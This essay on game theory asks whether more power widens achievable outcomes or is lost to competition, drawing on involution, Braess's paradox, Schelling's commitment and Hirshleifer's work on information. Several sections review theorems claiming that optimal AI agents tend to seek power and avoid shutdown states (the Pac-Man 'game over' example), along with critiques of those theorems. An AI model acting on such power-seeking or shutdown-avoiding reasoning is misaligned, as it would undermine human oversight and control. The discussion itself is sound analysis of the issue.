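# Does Greater Power Widen What Can Be Achieved, or Is It Consumed by Competition?

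## What power, feasible options and involution mean

An agent has power to the extent that it can bring about outcomes it wants, across many possible goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with nearly anything, while the key to one garden shed helps with very little. The agent can be a person, a firm, a state or a piece of software. A stronger agent can do everything it did before and some new things as well. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on other agents' choices, gives some reason to doubt that this always leaves the agent better off. Its rivals may also grow stronger, or change their behaviour in response, and the new ability can then go into keeping pace. A popular Chinese word for this pattern is *neijuan*, or involution in English. The question of whether more power helps comes up for farmers, students, armies and, lately, the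 companies that build AI systems.

Suppose two firms sell similar software to the same customers. One doubles its capability, meaning that it hires and equips enough engineers and salespeople to do twice as much, and can now take on projects it used to turn down. But if its only rival also doubles its capability and the customers' budgets stay the same, both firms may work harder for the same sales. The first firm seems to have gained power, since its staff can do more, but saying only that seems incomplete, because its sales may not have grown.

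The trouble is that the word "power" runs three questions together:

1. Does the agent have more actions open to it?
2. Does the agent end up better off once the others have responded?
3. Does the group as a whole end up better off?

The software firm clearly has more actions to choose from. Whether it earns more depends on its rival, and whether the two firms together earn more depends on the customers. Answering yes to one of these three questions doesn't answer the other two.

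### One small game

Suppose customers spend $90 million a year and divide it between firm A and firm B in proportion to capability. Equal firms get $45 million each. A firm with twice its rival's capability gets two thirds, or $60 million, and the rival gets $30 million. Doubling capability costs a firm $10 million a year. The table shows what each firm has left after any such cost, in millions of dollars, with A's figure first.

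| | B stays as it is | B doubles |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays as it is** | 45, 45 | 30, 50 |
| **A doubles** | 50, 30 | 35, 35 |

If B stays as it is, A gets 50 by doubling and 45 by not doubling. If B doubles, A gets 35 by doubling and 30 by not doubling. Doubling gives A 5 more in either case, so game theorists call it a dominant choice, meaning one that beats the alternatives whatever the other players choose. B is in the same position, so both firms double and each ends up with 35.

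That result is an equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. A firm that dropped back by itself would fall from 35 to 30. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, and both of these firms would prefer the 45 they started with. Returning both to 45 would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off, but neither firm can bring it about alone. A social dilemma is a game in which each player does better by making a choice that leaves all of them worse off when they all make it. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example.

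Before the cost of doubling is subtracted, the firms are playing a constant-sum game, because their shares of the customers' money add up to 90 whatever they do. In a constant-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so no Pareto improvement is possible. In the full table, which includes the cost of doubling, the two firms together keep 90 if neither doubles, 80 if one does and 70 if both do. People often call this kind of rivalry "zero-sum", which understates the harm because the combined total falls. If doubling were free, both firms would still double and each would still get 45, so the cost of doubling is what makes them poorer.

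Now change one assumption. Better-equipped firms build better products, and customers spend an extra 30 for each firm that doubles. Two doubled firms then share 150 and keep 65 each. Doubling is still the dominant choice and the firms still race, but this time both come out ahead. The dividing line is easy to work out: with both firms doubled, the pair gains if the extra spending is more than the 20 that they jointly paid to double. (A firm that stood still while its rival doubled would slip from 45 to 40 even in this growing market, while the two firms' combined takings rose from 90 to 110. So the group can gain while one of its members loses.)

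The firms bought a different kind of ability in each version. Productive capability increases the total available, while contest capability increases one agent's share at its rivals' expense. Most real skills probably do some of both. A good salesperson, for example, wins orders from a competitor and also finds customers who would otherwise have bought nothing.

### More actions, fewer outcomes

The options open to an agent are usually called its feasible set. The term can mean either the actions the agent can take or the outcomes it can bring about, and the difference matters a great deal here.

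In the first table's example, each firm had one action before doubling became possible, which was to carry on, and it got 45. Afterwards each firm has two actions. But once B has doubled, A's two actions lead to 35 and 30, so A can no longer get 45, even though it can still carry on with the same staff, product and prices.

This happens because an outcome depends on both firms' choices. Extra actions can only add to the outcomes A can reach or leave them unchanged while B's choice stays fixed, but A may face a different set of outcomes if B's choice changes. Even without a rival, a firm can gain actions without gaining outcomes, because the new actions may all produce the same result. For example, a firm that finds a tenth way to advertise to people who already know its product has one more action but most likely no new outcome.

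### From decorative art to exam cramming

The table covers a single round of doubling. If the firms face the same choice each year, effort keeps rising while sales stay flat. This is roughly what people now mean by involution, though the word originally meant something else.

The word "involution" comes from the Latin *involutum*, "turned or rolled up", according to Guo in *“内卷化”概念新理解* (a new reading of the concept of involution). The American anthropologist Alexander Goldenweiser gave it a social meaning in a four-page essay of 1936, using examples from art. Maori decorative art looks lavish, but each design consists of only a few elements, arranged in more and more elaborate ways. In late Gothic art, the basic forms had settled, and artists put their remaining invention into detail. Goldenweiser described this process, which does not require competition, as "progressive complication, a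 variety within uniformity, virtuosity within monotony" (quoted in Kyoto University's *内卷 (involution)*, 2022).

Clifford Geertz, another American anthropologist, borrowed the word for *Agricultural Involution* (1963), his book on Indonesia. Javanese rice farmers had little capital and no room to expand outward, so a growing population worked the same fields. Land use, tenancy and shared labour became more intricate, and everyone got a living, though a meagre one. Geertz called the process self-defeating, but it sounds more like sharing than rivalry. Liu and Qiu (2004), in *“内卷化”概念辨析* (an analysis of the concept), take the core meaning from these passages to be that a system grows more elaborate inside when something blocks its outward growth. They compare it to a painter with a fixed canvas and set of colours, who can only mix the colours in more complicated ways. Under this definition,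 the painting may either gain or lose value.

Philip Huang, a historian of rural China, added diminishing marginal returns to the definition of involution, meaning that each extra day of work adds less output than the one before. He did so in books on the north China plain and the Yangzi delta, published in Chinese in 1986 and 1992. He distinguished three kinds of rural change. In intensification, output grows in step with labour. In involution, output grows but each extra day of work adds less. In development, output grows faster than labour. Under involution, a household could therefore earn more over the year while its members earned less per day, which Huang called growth without development.

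Liu and Qiu think Huang misread Geertz, who wrote that wet rice could absorb more workers without much loss of income per head. Huang, in *农业内卷和官僚内卷* (on agricultural and bureaucratic involution), draws instead on the same book's comparison of Java with Japan, and concludes that output in Java did not rise as much as labour did. The book seems to contain some support for both readings.

The other half of Liu and Qiu's complaint matters more for a usable definition, because it rules out defining involution by marginal returns alone. A profit-seeking firm keeps hiring after each new worker has begun to add less than the last, as long as the worker still brings in more than the wage. If falling marginal returns were enough for involution, almost every well-run firm would be involuted. The threshold could instead be the point where extra work earns less than the going wage, but then two equally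 poor families doing identical work would be classified differently if only one of them lived in a society with a labour market.

In *Why Is Involution (Not Evolution or Revolution) the Central Concept*, Huang (2025) explains *neijuan*, the Chinese term for involution, as "rolling up inward" towards a condition that gets tighter and harder to change. He contrasts it with evolution, which is gradual change, and revolution, which replaces the basic system.

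The popular meaning is different again. *Neijuan* was one of China's top ten buzzwords of 2020, as Jiexiu Chen of Shanghai Jiao Tong University notes, and people were by then applying it to overtime, schooling and even motherhood. In *现在流行的“内卷”，从 34 年前就开始被误读*, a Beijing News article on the word's misreadings, Luo describes selection tests with inflated degree requirements and obscure questions. These measure nothing relevant to the job or course, and are used only because the organisers need some way to eliminate people. Luo thinks Chinese readers had misunderstood the term since it arrived in the 1980s, but that the misunderstood version turned out to sum things up surprisingly well.

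The anthropologist Xiang Biao described the shift in an interview, Sixth Tone's *How One Obscure Word Captures Urban China's Unhappiness*. The older involution was repetitive and lacked competition, while the newer one is a trap that takes a lot of energy because people have to keep surpassing each other. Xiang thinks the newer kind occurs only where everyone wants the same things and pursues them by the same methods, a third party such as an examiner or a boss decides who has won, and leaving is hard. The third party may also have created the scarcity. To show how hard leaving can be, he mentions a postgraduate who applied for a job at McDonald's, where the manager first asked whether he had considered what his parents might think. Xiang cares about whether the competitors get anything out of competing, however fierce the competition is.

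Huang explains the new usage similarly but puts more weight on administration. The number of university places has grown, but the number of candidates has grown faster, and officials rank everybody by a single score. Once a few schools raise their scores through longer hours, the others have to follow or lose out. The situation matches the two-firm table, with study hours in place of engineers and university places in place of the customers' money.

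### A working definition

Involution, in the competitive sense, happens when effort, skill or complexity in a competition rises without a matching rise in what the competitors obtain as a group.

The word "competition" excludes Goldenweiser's artists, and also Geertz's farmers unless they were competing for something. "As a group" allows for individual winners, such as the students who get into the best university. "Matching" makes involution a matter of degree. In the first version of the software example, the firms together spend 20 more and get nothing more in return, which is pure involution. If customers had spent an extra 10 in total, the firms would have recovered half of the added cost and each would have ended with 40, still less than it started with. When the growing market brings in an extra 60, there is no involution, however hard the firms compete.

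The definition compares the competitors' total gain with their total added effort, so falling marginal returns alone do not meet it, and the well-run firm in Liu and Qiu's objection does not count as a case of involution. Measuring effort is still a problem. For example, an evening that a seventeen-year-old spends cramming has no market wage, so someone has to decide how to value it.

Ordinary competition can look like involution to producers. In the textbook competitive market, rivals undercut one another until no firm earns more than a normal return on the money and work it has put in. But firms still earn that normal return, because buyers pay for the wages, the materials and the use of the capital. Under involution, people who put in added effort get back too little to cover it. Ordinary competition also passes the lost profit on to buyers. When a bakery finds a cheaper way to make bread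 and has to cut its prices because every other bakery has found it too, the people who eat bread get the saving. Extra hours of cramming for a fixed number of places benefit nobody, unless the pupils happen to learn something useful.

In many cases, competition is involution among the firms, as defined above, but may still be a gain for society. In a long price war, for example, firms can put in effort that they never earn back while buyers get better and cheaper goods. The software customers spend the same 90 as before, but two better-equipped firms now compete for it. Any gain to the customers could easily exceed the 20 that the firms lost, but it isn't in the table, which covers only the firms.

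## One decision maker: why extra options cannot hurt, and the exceptions

The software firm lost its 45 because another firm was choosing too. A chooser with nobody else to worry about can't lose by gaining options, provided a few assumptions hold. The proof is short. Let S be the set of outcomes that an agent can bring about, and let L be a larger set that contains everything in S. The best outcome in S is also in L, so the best outcome in L is at least as good:

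If S ⊆ L, then max u(x) over L ≥ max u(x) over S,

where u(x) is the value of outcome x to the agent. If the new outcomes are all worse than the old best, the agent ignores them and loses nothing.

The proof assumes that choosing takes no time, effort or money, that the agent picks the best outcome it can get, and that an outcome's value doesn't depend on the other options. The result also holds when outcomes are uncertain. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats each plan as a lottery, meaning a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. In his simplest definition, an agent gains power when it keeps all its old lotteries and gets some new ones. If it ranks lotteries by expected value, the new ones can't leave it worse off, though they may not leave it better off. For the agent to be strictly better off under practically any goal, the new lotteries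 must extend the old ones in every direction, as extra money or energy roughly does.

### How much another option adds

The proof establishes that extra options cannot hurt, but not how much they help. To calculate that in a simple case, suppose each option's value is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of k options is below x only if all k are, which has probability x^k. The average value of the best option is the area under 1 − x^k between 0 and 1, which is k/(k+1).

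| Number of options | Average value of the best | Gain from adding one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.083 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

The second option adds about eighteen times as much as the tenth. The gains would shrink even faster if the options were similar, as the firm's ten ways to advertise are.

### Options for later, and free information

People often have to decide which options to keep before they know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people might rank menus from which they will choose one item later. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu inside it, a property that the economist Sadowski calls monotonicity. But he allowed two menus combined to be strictly better than either one alone, which wouldn't happen if people already knew what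 they were going to pick. Someone who ranks menus in this way behaves as if uncertain about their own future tastes, and values a menu M at

V(M) = Σ p(s) × max u_s(x) over M,

where s is a possible future taste, p(s) is its weight, and u_s(x) is the value of item x to a person with that taste.

Suppose a traveller is equally likely to want an early or a late train home. A ticket is worth 10 to her if it is for the train she turns out to want, and 4 if it is for the other. A ticket for one fixed train is therefore worth 7 on average, while a ticket valid on both is worth 10. She should pay up to 3 extra for the flexible ticket, even though she will use only one train. This extra 3 is the option value, and it would be zero if she already knew which train she wanted.

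Free information helps for much the same reason. Suppose a firm can launch a product that earns $10 million if demand is high and loses $6 million if it is low, with even odds. Launching without knowing the demand earns $2 million on average. If a free survey reveals the demand beforehand, the firm launches only when demand is high and earns $5 million on average. A less accurate survey would be worth less than that $3 million difference, but never less than zero, because the firm could ignore the results and launch anyway. Tarsney makes this argument in terms of sets. An agent with information can still do the same thing whatever it learns, so it keeps all its old lotteries. He links the argument to a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, that free information never has negative value for an agent of this kind. In the early 1950s, another statistician, David Blackwell, showed that one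 source of information is at least as good as another for every decision maker exactly when adding random noise to the first source's reports could reproduce the second's.

### Measuring power across many goals

These results compare one set of options with a larger one that contains it. Most real choices open some doors and close others, and comparing them takes a number. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proposed one, which they write in capitals as POWER. Their agent lives in a Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states in which the results of an action depend only on the current state and the action. The definition is

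POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

- s is the state the agent is in.
- R is a reward function, which gives every state a number and stands for a goal. R(s) is the reward for being in s.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's patience. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now.
- V*(s, γ) is the total reward, from s onwards, that the agent collects if it acts perfectly for the goal R.
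- E takes the average over many goals, drawn from a distribution that the analyst has to choose.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step, which stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

When each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent that stays in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, and an agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3 (the first two rows of the table above). If the agent can stay in only one of the two states and has to keep leaving and returning to the other, its POWER is about 0.58 when it is very patient.

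The main theorems are about what holds for "most" goals, which they define by comparing all the versions of a goal made by shuffling which state gets which reward. Suppose one state offers copies of all of a second state's possible futures under different labels, and perhaps other futures too. Then at least as many of the shuffled goals give the first state higher POWER than the second as give it lower. The proof swaps the rewards of matching states, which pairs each goal that favours the second state with one that favours the first, so the goals favouring the second can never be a majority.

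A similar theorem covers actions. If two actions lead to separate regions, and one region contains a copy of the other, then going to the larger region is optimal for most goals in the same sense. In Pac-Man, for instance, death leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves open thousands of long-run patterns of play. If the agent maximises its long-run average reward, staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score.

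Gaining POWER isn't always optimal, however. Turner and colleagues give a small example in which going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast to only 2/3, yet going northeast is optimal with probability 2/3. The detour north adds options that the agent usually doesn't need.

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reaches a related result in a different way, although he doubts most claims that agents with very different goals will seek the same things. Suppose an agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends once it takes one. If there are five prizes and the agent's tastes are random, today's prize is its favourite only one time in five, so it should usually wait. The game has no penalty for waiting. By contrast, Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he values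 the time it would take more than the money.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems assume that the world is finite, that the agent can see all of it, and that the agent acts optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't see everything in real tasks and that trained systems rarely act optimally. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists later theorems that cover some imperfect agents and agents with goals learned in training. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has also argued that trained systems don't aim at reward.

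A more basic objection is that the number of possible bad goals is little evidence of which goals an upbringing, or a training process, will produce. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, considers someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Shuffling these values gives a person who values robbing her at 1 and helping her at −100. The theorem counts both versions equally, but Thorstad doesn't think the decent person could easily have turned out the other way, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes wouldn't make that any more likely.

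His other example replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge closed network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it and never leaving. A sensible agent would presumably see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike. If so, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do, even in the original example with a single shutdown state. This seems right, since a model can contain many distinct states whose differences don't matter to the agent.

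Tarsney shows that some positions cannot be ranked without knowing something about the agent's goals. His example has ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second position, where it gets that outcome 25% of the time instead of 11%. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better in the first, where it can avoid that outcome for certain instead of getting it 8% of the time. POWER would give both positions a number, but their order would depend on which goals the analyst included in the average.

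These objections mainly weaken the use of the theorems to predict what AI systems will want. The basic result still holds, because an agent with a known goal can ignore any added outcomes it doesn't like.

### When extra options do harm

Ignoring an option may take work. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Harmful Options* gives the example of a chess program, which could be unbeatable and one line long if the winning move were the only legal one. With more legal moves, it has to compute, so we can no longer assume that choosing takes no effort. Suppose that examining each option subtracts 0.02 from the payoff, on the scale of the table above. Examining k options and taking the best then yields k/(k+1) − 0.02k on average, which peaks at 0.74 with six options and drops to 0.55 with twenty. An agent that could stop after six would lose nothing from the other fourteen, so the harm comes from having to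 look at everything, or from the effort of deciding when to stop.

Temptation can make extra options harmful even when the agent knows exactly what it should choose. The economist Robert Strotz observed in the 1950s that the plan a person thinks best today may not seem best to them when the time comes to carry it out. Someone who foresees this can gain by removing options in advance, as Ulysses did by having his sailors tie him to the mast. Temptation breaks the assumption that the agent will pick what it now considers best.

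Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, also economists, added in 2001 that temptation can hurt people who resist it. In their model, each option x has an ordinary value u(x) and a pull v(x), and a menu is worth

max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where both maxima run over the whole menu. Say that an evening of work has a value of 10 and no pull, while an evening of videos has a value of 4 and a pull of 5. With the phone locked away, the evening is worth 10. With the phone on the desk, the person still works, since 10 beats 4 + 5, but the effort of resisting costs 5 and the evening is worth only 5. If the pull were 7, the person would give in and get 4. In this model the value of working depends on what else is on the menu, contrary to the proof. Yudkowsky imagines a devil who ruins someone's life purely by offering deals that the victim never accepts.

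He also draws on psychologist Barry Schwartz's claim that large selections make people less satisfied with what they pick. That evidence is weaker, and a reader commenting on the essay cites later research that found no significant effect.

Extra options can also hurt an agent that makes mistakes, because it may not pick the best one. With nine options, an agent that chooses at random gets 0.50 on average, while a perfect chooser gets 0.90. Adding a bad option lowers the random chooser's average. Another comment on *Harmful Options* compares a blind choice between a lady and a tiger with one among a lady and two tigers. A chooser who knew which door was new could skip it, but if the doors are identical, the chance of getting the lady falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

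Turner and colleagues describe a version of this problem for POWER. In their example, going left leads to two final states, both easy to reach. Going right leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomical number. With the even rewards used above, a perfect agent averages 3/4 by going right and 2/3 by going left. An agent that will never find the two rare actions averages 1/2 on the right, so it should go left. Similarly, anyone could pick next week's winning lottery numbers, but it would be odd to count that as power.

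The hardest exception involves prediction. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box B if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent to also take an open box A containing $1,000. If the agent is only able to take B, the predictor foresees this and the agent gets the million. Suppose instead that the agent is able to take both boxes, and does so because its choice can't change what is already in B. The predictor foresees this too and leaves B empty, so the agent gets $1,000, which is $999,000 less than it would have got without the extra option.

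Yudkowsky doesn't count this as harm to an ideal agent, which in his view would keep taking only B and have no reason to regret the extra option. People who defend taking both boxes would presumably answer that the predictor pays agents for having a certain disposition, and that no way of choosing can be blamed for that. On either view, the old option lost its value for the agent that takes both, since B alone was worth $1 million before the new option arrived and nothing afterwards.

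Gallow builds a similar case against free information. An agent that wants paperclips receives 100 of them in advance if a perfect predictor foresaw that it would later hand over 1. Before the prediction is revealed, the agent can pay 90 paperclips to avoid hearing it. Suppose the agent judges each act by how glad it would be to learn that it had done that act. If it hears the prediction, it has no reason left to hand over the 1, so it refuses. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent ends with nothing. If it stays ignorant, handing over the 1 is good news about the 100, so it does so and ends with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. An agent that looks ahead will therefore pay the 90. An agent that could commit to a plan would hear the prediction, hand over the 1 anyway and end with 99.

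### A world that reacts

Perfect predictors are rare, but people, firms and governments guess at one another's abilities all the time and adjust to them. In practice, the assumption that the world does not react to what an agent can do therefore fails more often than the others. The model behind POWER makes this assumption, because its rules for moving from state to state stay the same however powerful the agent becomes. Turner and colleagues leave open the question of when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

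Tarsney gives an example in which the assumption holds. Several friends are ordering a pizza, and all of them are so deferential that any one could get any topping just by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza, in Tarsney's sense, without reducing anyone else's. If two of them cared strongly about different toppings, each could get their way only if the other couldn't prevent it. Even an option that an agent never uses can change how others treat the agent. For example, a firm's suppliers may quote higher prices as soon as they hear that its budget has grown, before it has spent any of the new money.

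## Several players: how a new ability can make its owner or everyone worse off

A landowner wants a partner to build a mill on her land. If he stays away, each of them earns 1. If he builds it and they share the profits, each earns 2. At first she has no legal way to take the mill from him, so he builds. Then the law changes and lets her seize it, which would give her 3 and leave him with nothing.

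| | Landowner gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| He stays away | 1 | 1 |
| He builds, she shares | 2 | 2 |
| He builds, she seizes (possible only under the new law) | 3 | 0 |

The partner can work out that she would seize the mill once it was built, because she would then earn 3 instead of 2. So he stays away, and the ability to seize the mill lowers her income from 2 to 1 even though she never uses it. The proof for a single decision maker doesn't apply here, because his choice depends on what she is able to do.

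She would gladly promise to share, but she would have no reason to keep the promise after he had built the mill. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) sees the same problem behind textbooks' listing of the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. A company that couldn't be sued would struggle to borrow, since lenders couldn't hold it to its word. Schelling also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. Both would be better off if the prisoner had no way to talk. One solution is for the prisoner to commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, who can then blackmail him into silence.

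### When both sides gain the same ability

Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, can only hold their borders, and each gets a payoff of 3. If only A becomes able to attack, it can raise its payoff to 4 and leave B with 0. If both become able to attack, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B holds | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

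Attacking is the dominant choice for both states, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1. Either state would have welcomed being the only one with the new weapon, but both are worse off when both get it.

This is the same dilemma that the two software firms faced. The landowner could recover her 2 by restricting her own options, but a state that disarms alone gets 0, less than the 1 it gets by fighting. Schelling points out that if the two sides act at the same moment, both must be able to make enforceable promises. If one acts first, only the other needs to bind itself to hold as long as the first does.

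States and people usually meet more than once, which can help. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) starts with a dilemma in which two friendly players get 30 each and two aggressive ones get 20 each, while a lone aggressor gets 50 and its victim gets 0. Playing this game twice changes nothing, because neither player has any reason to reward good behaviour in the last round. Myerson then replaces the second round with a different game. Two friendly players now get 50 each and two aggressive ones still get 20 each, but a lone aggressor gets only 40, so each player does best by matching the other's behaviour.

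Each player can now credibly threaten to be aggressive in round two if the other was aggressive in round one. Breaking the peace in round one gains a player 20 but loses them 30 in round two, so both stay friendly throughout and collect 80 each. Without the aggressive option in round two, that round yields 50 whatever happened before, so the threat disappears, both players are aggressive in round one, and each collects only 70. An unused option that looks purely destructive can therefore be worth 10 to each player. It also carries a risk, because being aggressive in both rounds is an equilibrium too, and it yields only 40 each.

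### A free road that makes every journey longer

People can also harm one another by using a new option, even when nobody attacks or threatens anyone. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, either through town A or through town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide and always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly between the two routes, so each journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

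Now the government opens a free road between A and B that takes almost no time. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, which is less than 45 minutes. Every driver therefore does best by taking the narrow road to A, crossing to B and taking the other narrow road to End. Each journey then takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching routes alone. HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* shows that a single driver who goes back to the old route through A needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

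The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described this effect, now called Braess's paradox, in 1968. It occurs only when drivers choose their routes independently, as Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) emphasise in *The Braess Paradox*. To minimise the average journey time, a planner who could assign routes would send 500 drivers across the new road and 1,750 along each of the old routes. Each narrow road would then carry 2,250 cars and take 22.5 minutes, so the 500 would arrive in 45 minutes and everyone else in 67.5. The average would be about 64.7 minutes, slightly better than before, although the drivers would have to take turns for everyone to benefit. The new road therefore widens what the drivers can achieve together, saving about 20 seconds per journey on average, but it makes each journey 15 minutes longer when they choose for themselves.

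The computer scientists Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, as they do here, a new road can't increase total travel time by more than a third. The increase in this example is 23%. The paradox may also have occurred in reverse in real cities. Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway, though Seoul also reorganised its buses at around that time, which may explain some of the improvement.

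### Giving up options on purpose

If other people respond to what an agent can do, the agent may benefit from being able to do less. Schelling calls this commitment, meaning a voluntary and irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he had the idea as a graduate student while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, but not the book itself.

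His main example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The seller knows this and holds out for a high price. The buyer could say that he won't go above $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes a legally binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would have gained $3,000 before the bet, but now he would lose $2,000. Any price above $16,000 leaves him worse off than not buying at all, so he can truthfully tell the seller that he won't pay more. If the seller would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets his price.

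The bet works only if the seller knows about it and can't get it undone. Schelling notes that the seller might offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. Commitments that are harder to cancel often involve many people. For instance, union leaders may persuade their members that any deal below $2 an hour would be a disgrace, and then truthfully tell the employer that the members would throw them out for accepting $1.60.

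The seller may be trying the same thing. If he has already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000 when the buyer binds himself to $16,000, there is no sale and both lose. Giving everyone the ability to commit therefore doesn't benefit everyone. Haeringer and Renou note that when all players can commit themselves to single actions, nobody gains an advantage and they end up at an ordinary equilibrium. Bade, Haeringer and Renou prove in *Bilateral Commitment* that two players can reach a much wider range of outcomes if they can instead rule out several actions and leave the rest open, as a general does by burning a bridge. But except in special cases, these outcomes are inefficient, meaning that another outcome would have helped one player without hurting the other.

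### A forecast that destroys insurance

Free information can't hurt a single decision maker who can ignore it, but it can hurt a group, because each member also has to deal with others who have the information. For example, one farmer might live on a hill and another in a valley. In a wet year, the hill farmer harvests 100 sacks of grain and the valley farmer none. In a dry year, the reverse happens. Wet and dry years are equally likely. If the farmers agree in spring to share the harvest equally, each gets 50 sacks whatever the weather.

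Now someone publishes a perfect forecast before the farmers agree to share. The farmer with the good year ahead no longer wants to share, so each farmer gets either 100 sacks or nothing. Their average harvest is still 50 sacks, but they have lost their insurance. If a farmer's satisfaction is the square root of the number of sacks, the forecast lowers average satisfaction from about 7.1 to 5, the same as from 25 guaranteed sacks. Each farmer would give up as many as 25 of the 50 sacks to stop the forecast.

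Neither farmer can fix this by ignoring the forecast. If the hill farmer kept offering to share, the valley farmer would accept only when his own crop was about to fail. The hill farmer would then get 50 sacks in wet years and none in dry ones, which is worse than having no agreement.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) established the general result that people who only exchange goods, and who dislike risk, would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before they have traded. If the farmers sign first and hear the forecast afterwards, it does no harm. It may even help if they can act on it, for example by planting a crop that suits the weather, and Hirshleifer accepts that this gain could outweigh the added risk.

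He also shows that information can be valuable to one person but worthless to the group. In his numerical example, each person will have 200 units of corn if next year is good and 80 if it is bad, and people can trade claims on either harvest. Someone who secretly learns that the year will be good sells their now worthless claim on the bad year's 80 units and buys 133 more units for the good year. Advance knowledge of a bad year would raise this person's corn from 80 units to 200. If everyone hears the news, prices adjust at once and everyone still ends up with 200 or 80. The private gain comes entirely from other traders, so people may spend resources on finding information that doesn't benefit the group.

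Harmful information and harmful options are closely related. Gossner (2010) proves in *Ability and knowledge* that giving a player more information always amounts to giving it more strategies, and that extra strategies can always be represented as extra information. In the farmers' case, the forecast gives each farmer the new strategy of sharing only in bad years, and both would prefer that neither had it.

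### Secret options and renounced options

The landowner's partner stays away because he knows about the new law. If he didn't know, he would build the mill, she would seize it, and she would get 3. A completely secret option doesn't change anyone else's behaviour, so its owner is like a single decision maker and can't lose by having it.

But the partner may suspect that she can seize the mill. If he thinks the probability of this is q, building gives him 2(1 − q) on average and staying away gives him 1, so he builds only if q is below one half. If q is higher, he also stays away from landowners who have no such power but can't prove it. Some people's hidden abilities can therefore hurt others who don't have them.

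She can also give the option up. Suppose she deposits a bond with a bank and forfeits it if she seizes the mill. Any bond larger than 1 is enough, since seizing would then bring her less than the 2 she gets by sharing. The partner builds, and she never loses the bond. A new ability therefore can't harm its owner in this way if the owner can also renounce it visibly, irreversibly and in time. Schelling gives several examples of people who benefit from having no choice. A compulsory secret ballot frustrates voters who would like to sell their votes, but it protects those who might be threatened. A time lock on a bank vault similarly protects the staff, because there is no point in threatening people who can't open it.

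This reply works less well when several players have gained the ability. If both states secretly acquire the means to attack, both attack and each still gets 1. Neither can do better by giving up its own weapons, and a driver who avoids the new road adds five minutes to an already slow journey. These players are hurt mostly by what the others can now do, so they need a rule that binds everyone and works in practice. Myerson describes an institution as a set of rules that forbids some of the things people could physically do, such as grabbing the opponent's king in chess. He calls the rules enforceable if nobody would gain by breaking them while the others obey. A bare treaty between the two states fails this test, because a state that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 4 instead of 3. The treaty passes if an attacker can expect to lose more than 1 in fines, trade or reputation.

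### How often losing an option helps

These examples show that extra options can do harm, but not how often they do. For roads, Steinberg and Zangwill concluded in 1983 that, under certain assumptions, a random new route is about as likely to produce Braess's paradox as not. *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* uses simulation to study the question for games in general. Its program creates a two-player game with random payoffs between 0 and 1, finds all its equilibria, then deletes one of the first player's options and finds the equilibria again. If a game has several equilibria, the program averages their payoffs, weighting each equilibrium equally. The deletion counts as an improvement for a player whose average payoff goes up.

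Losing an option usually helped the player who lost it less than a third of the time, but it helped the other player about half the time. Reading the same pairs of games in reverse shows that gaining a random option usually hurts the player who gains it less than a third of the time, but hurts the other player about half the time. So in these games a new ability is more likely to hurt the other player than its owner, which seems intuitive.

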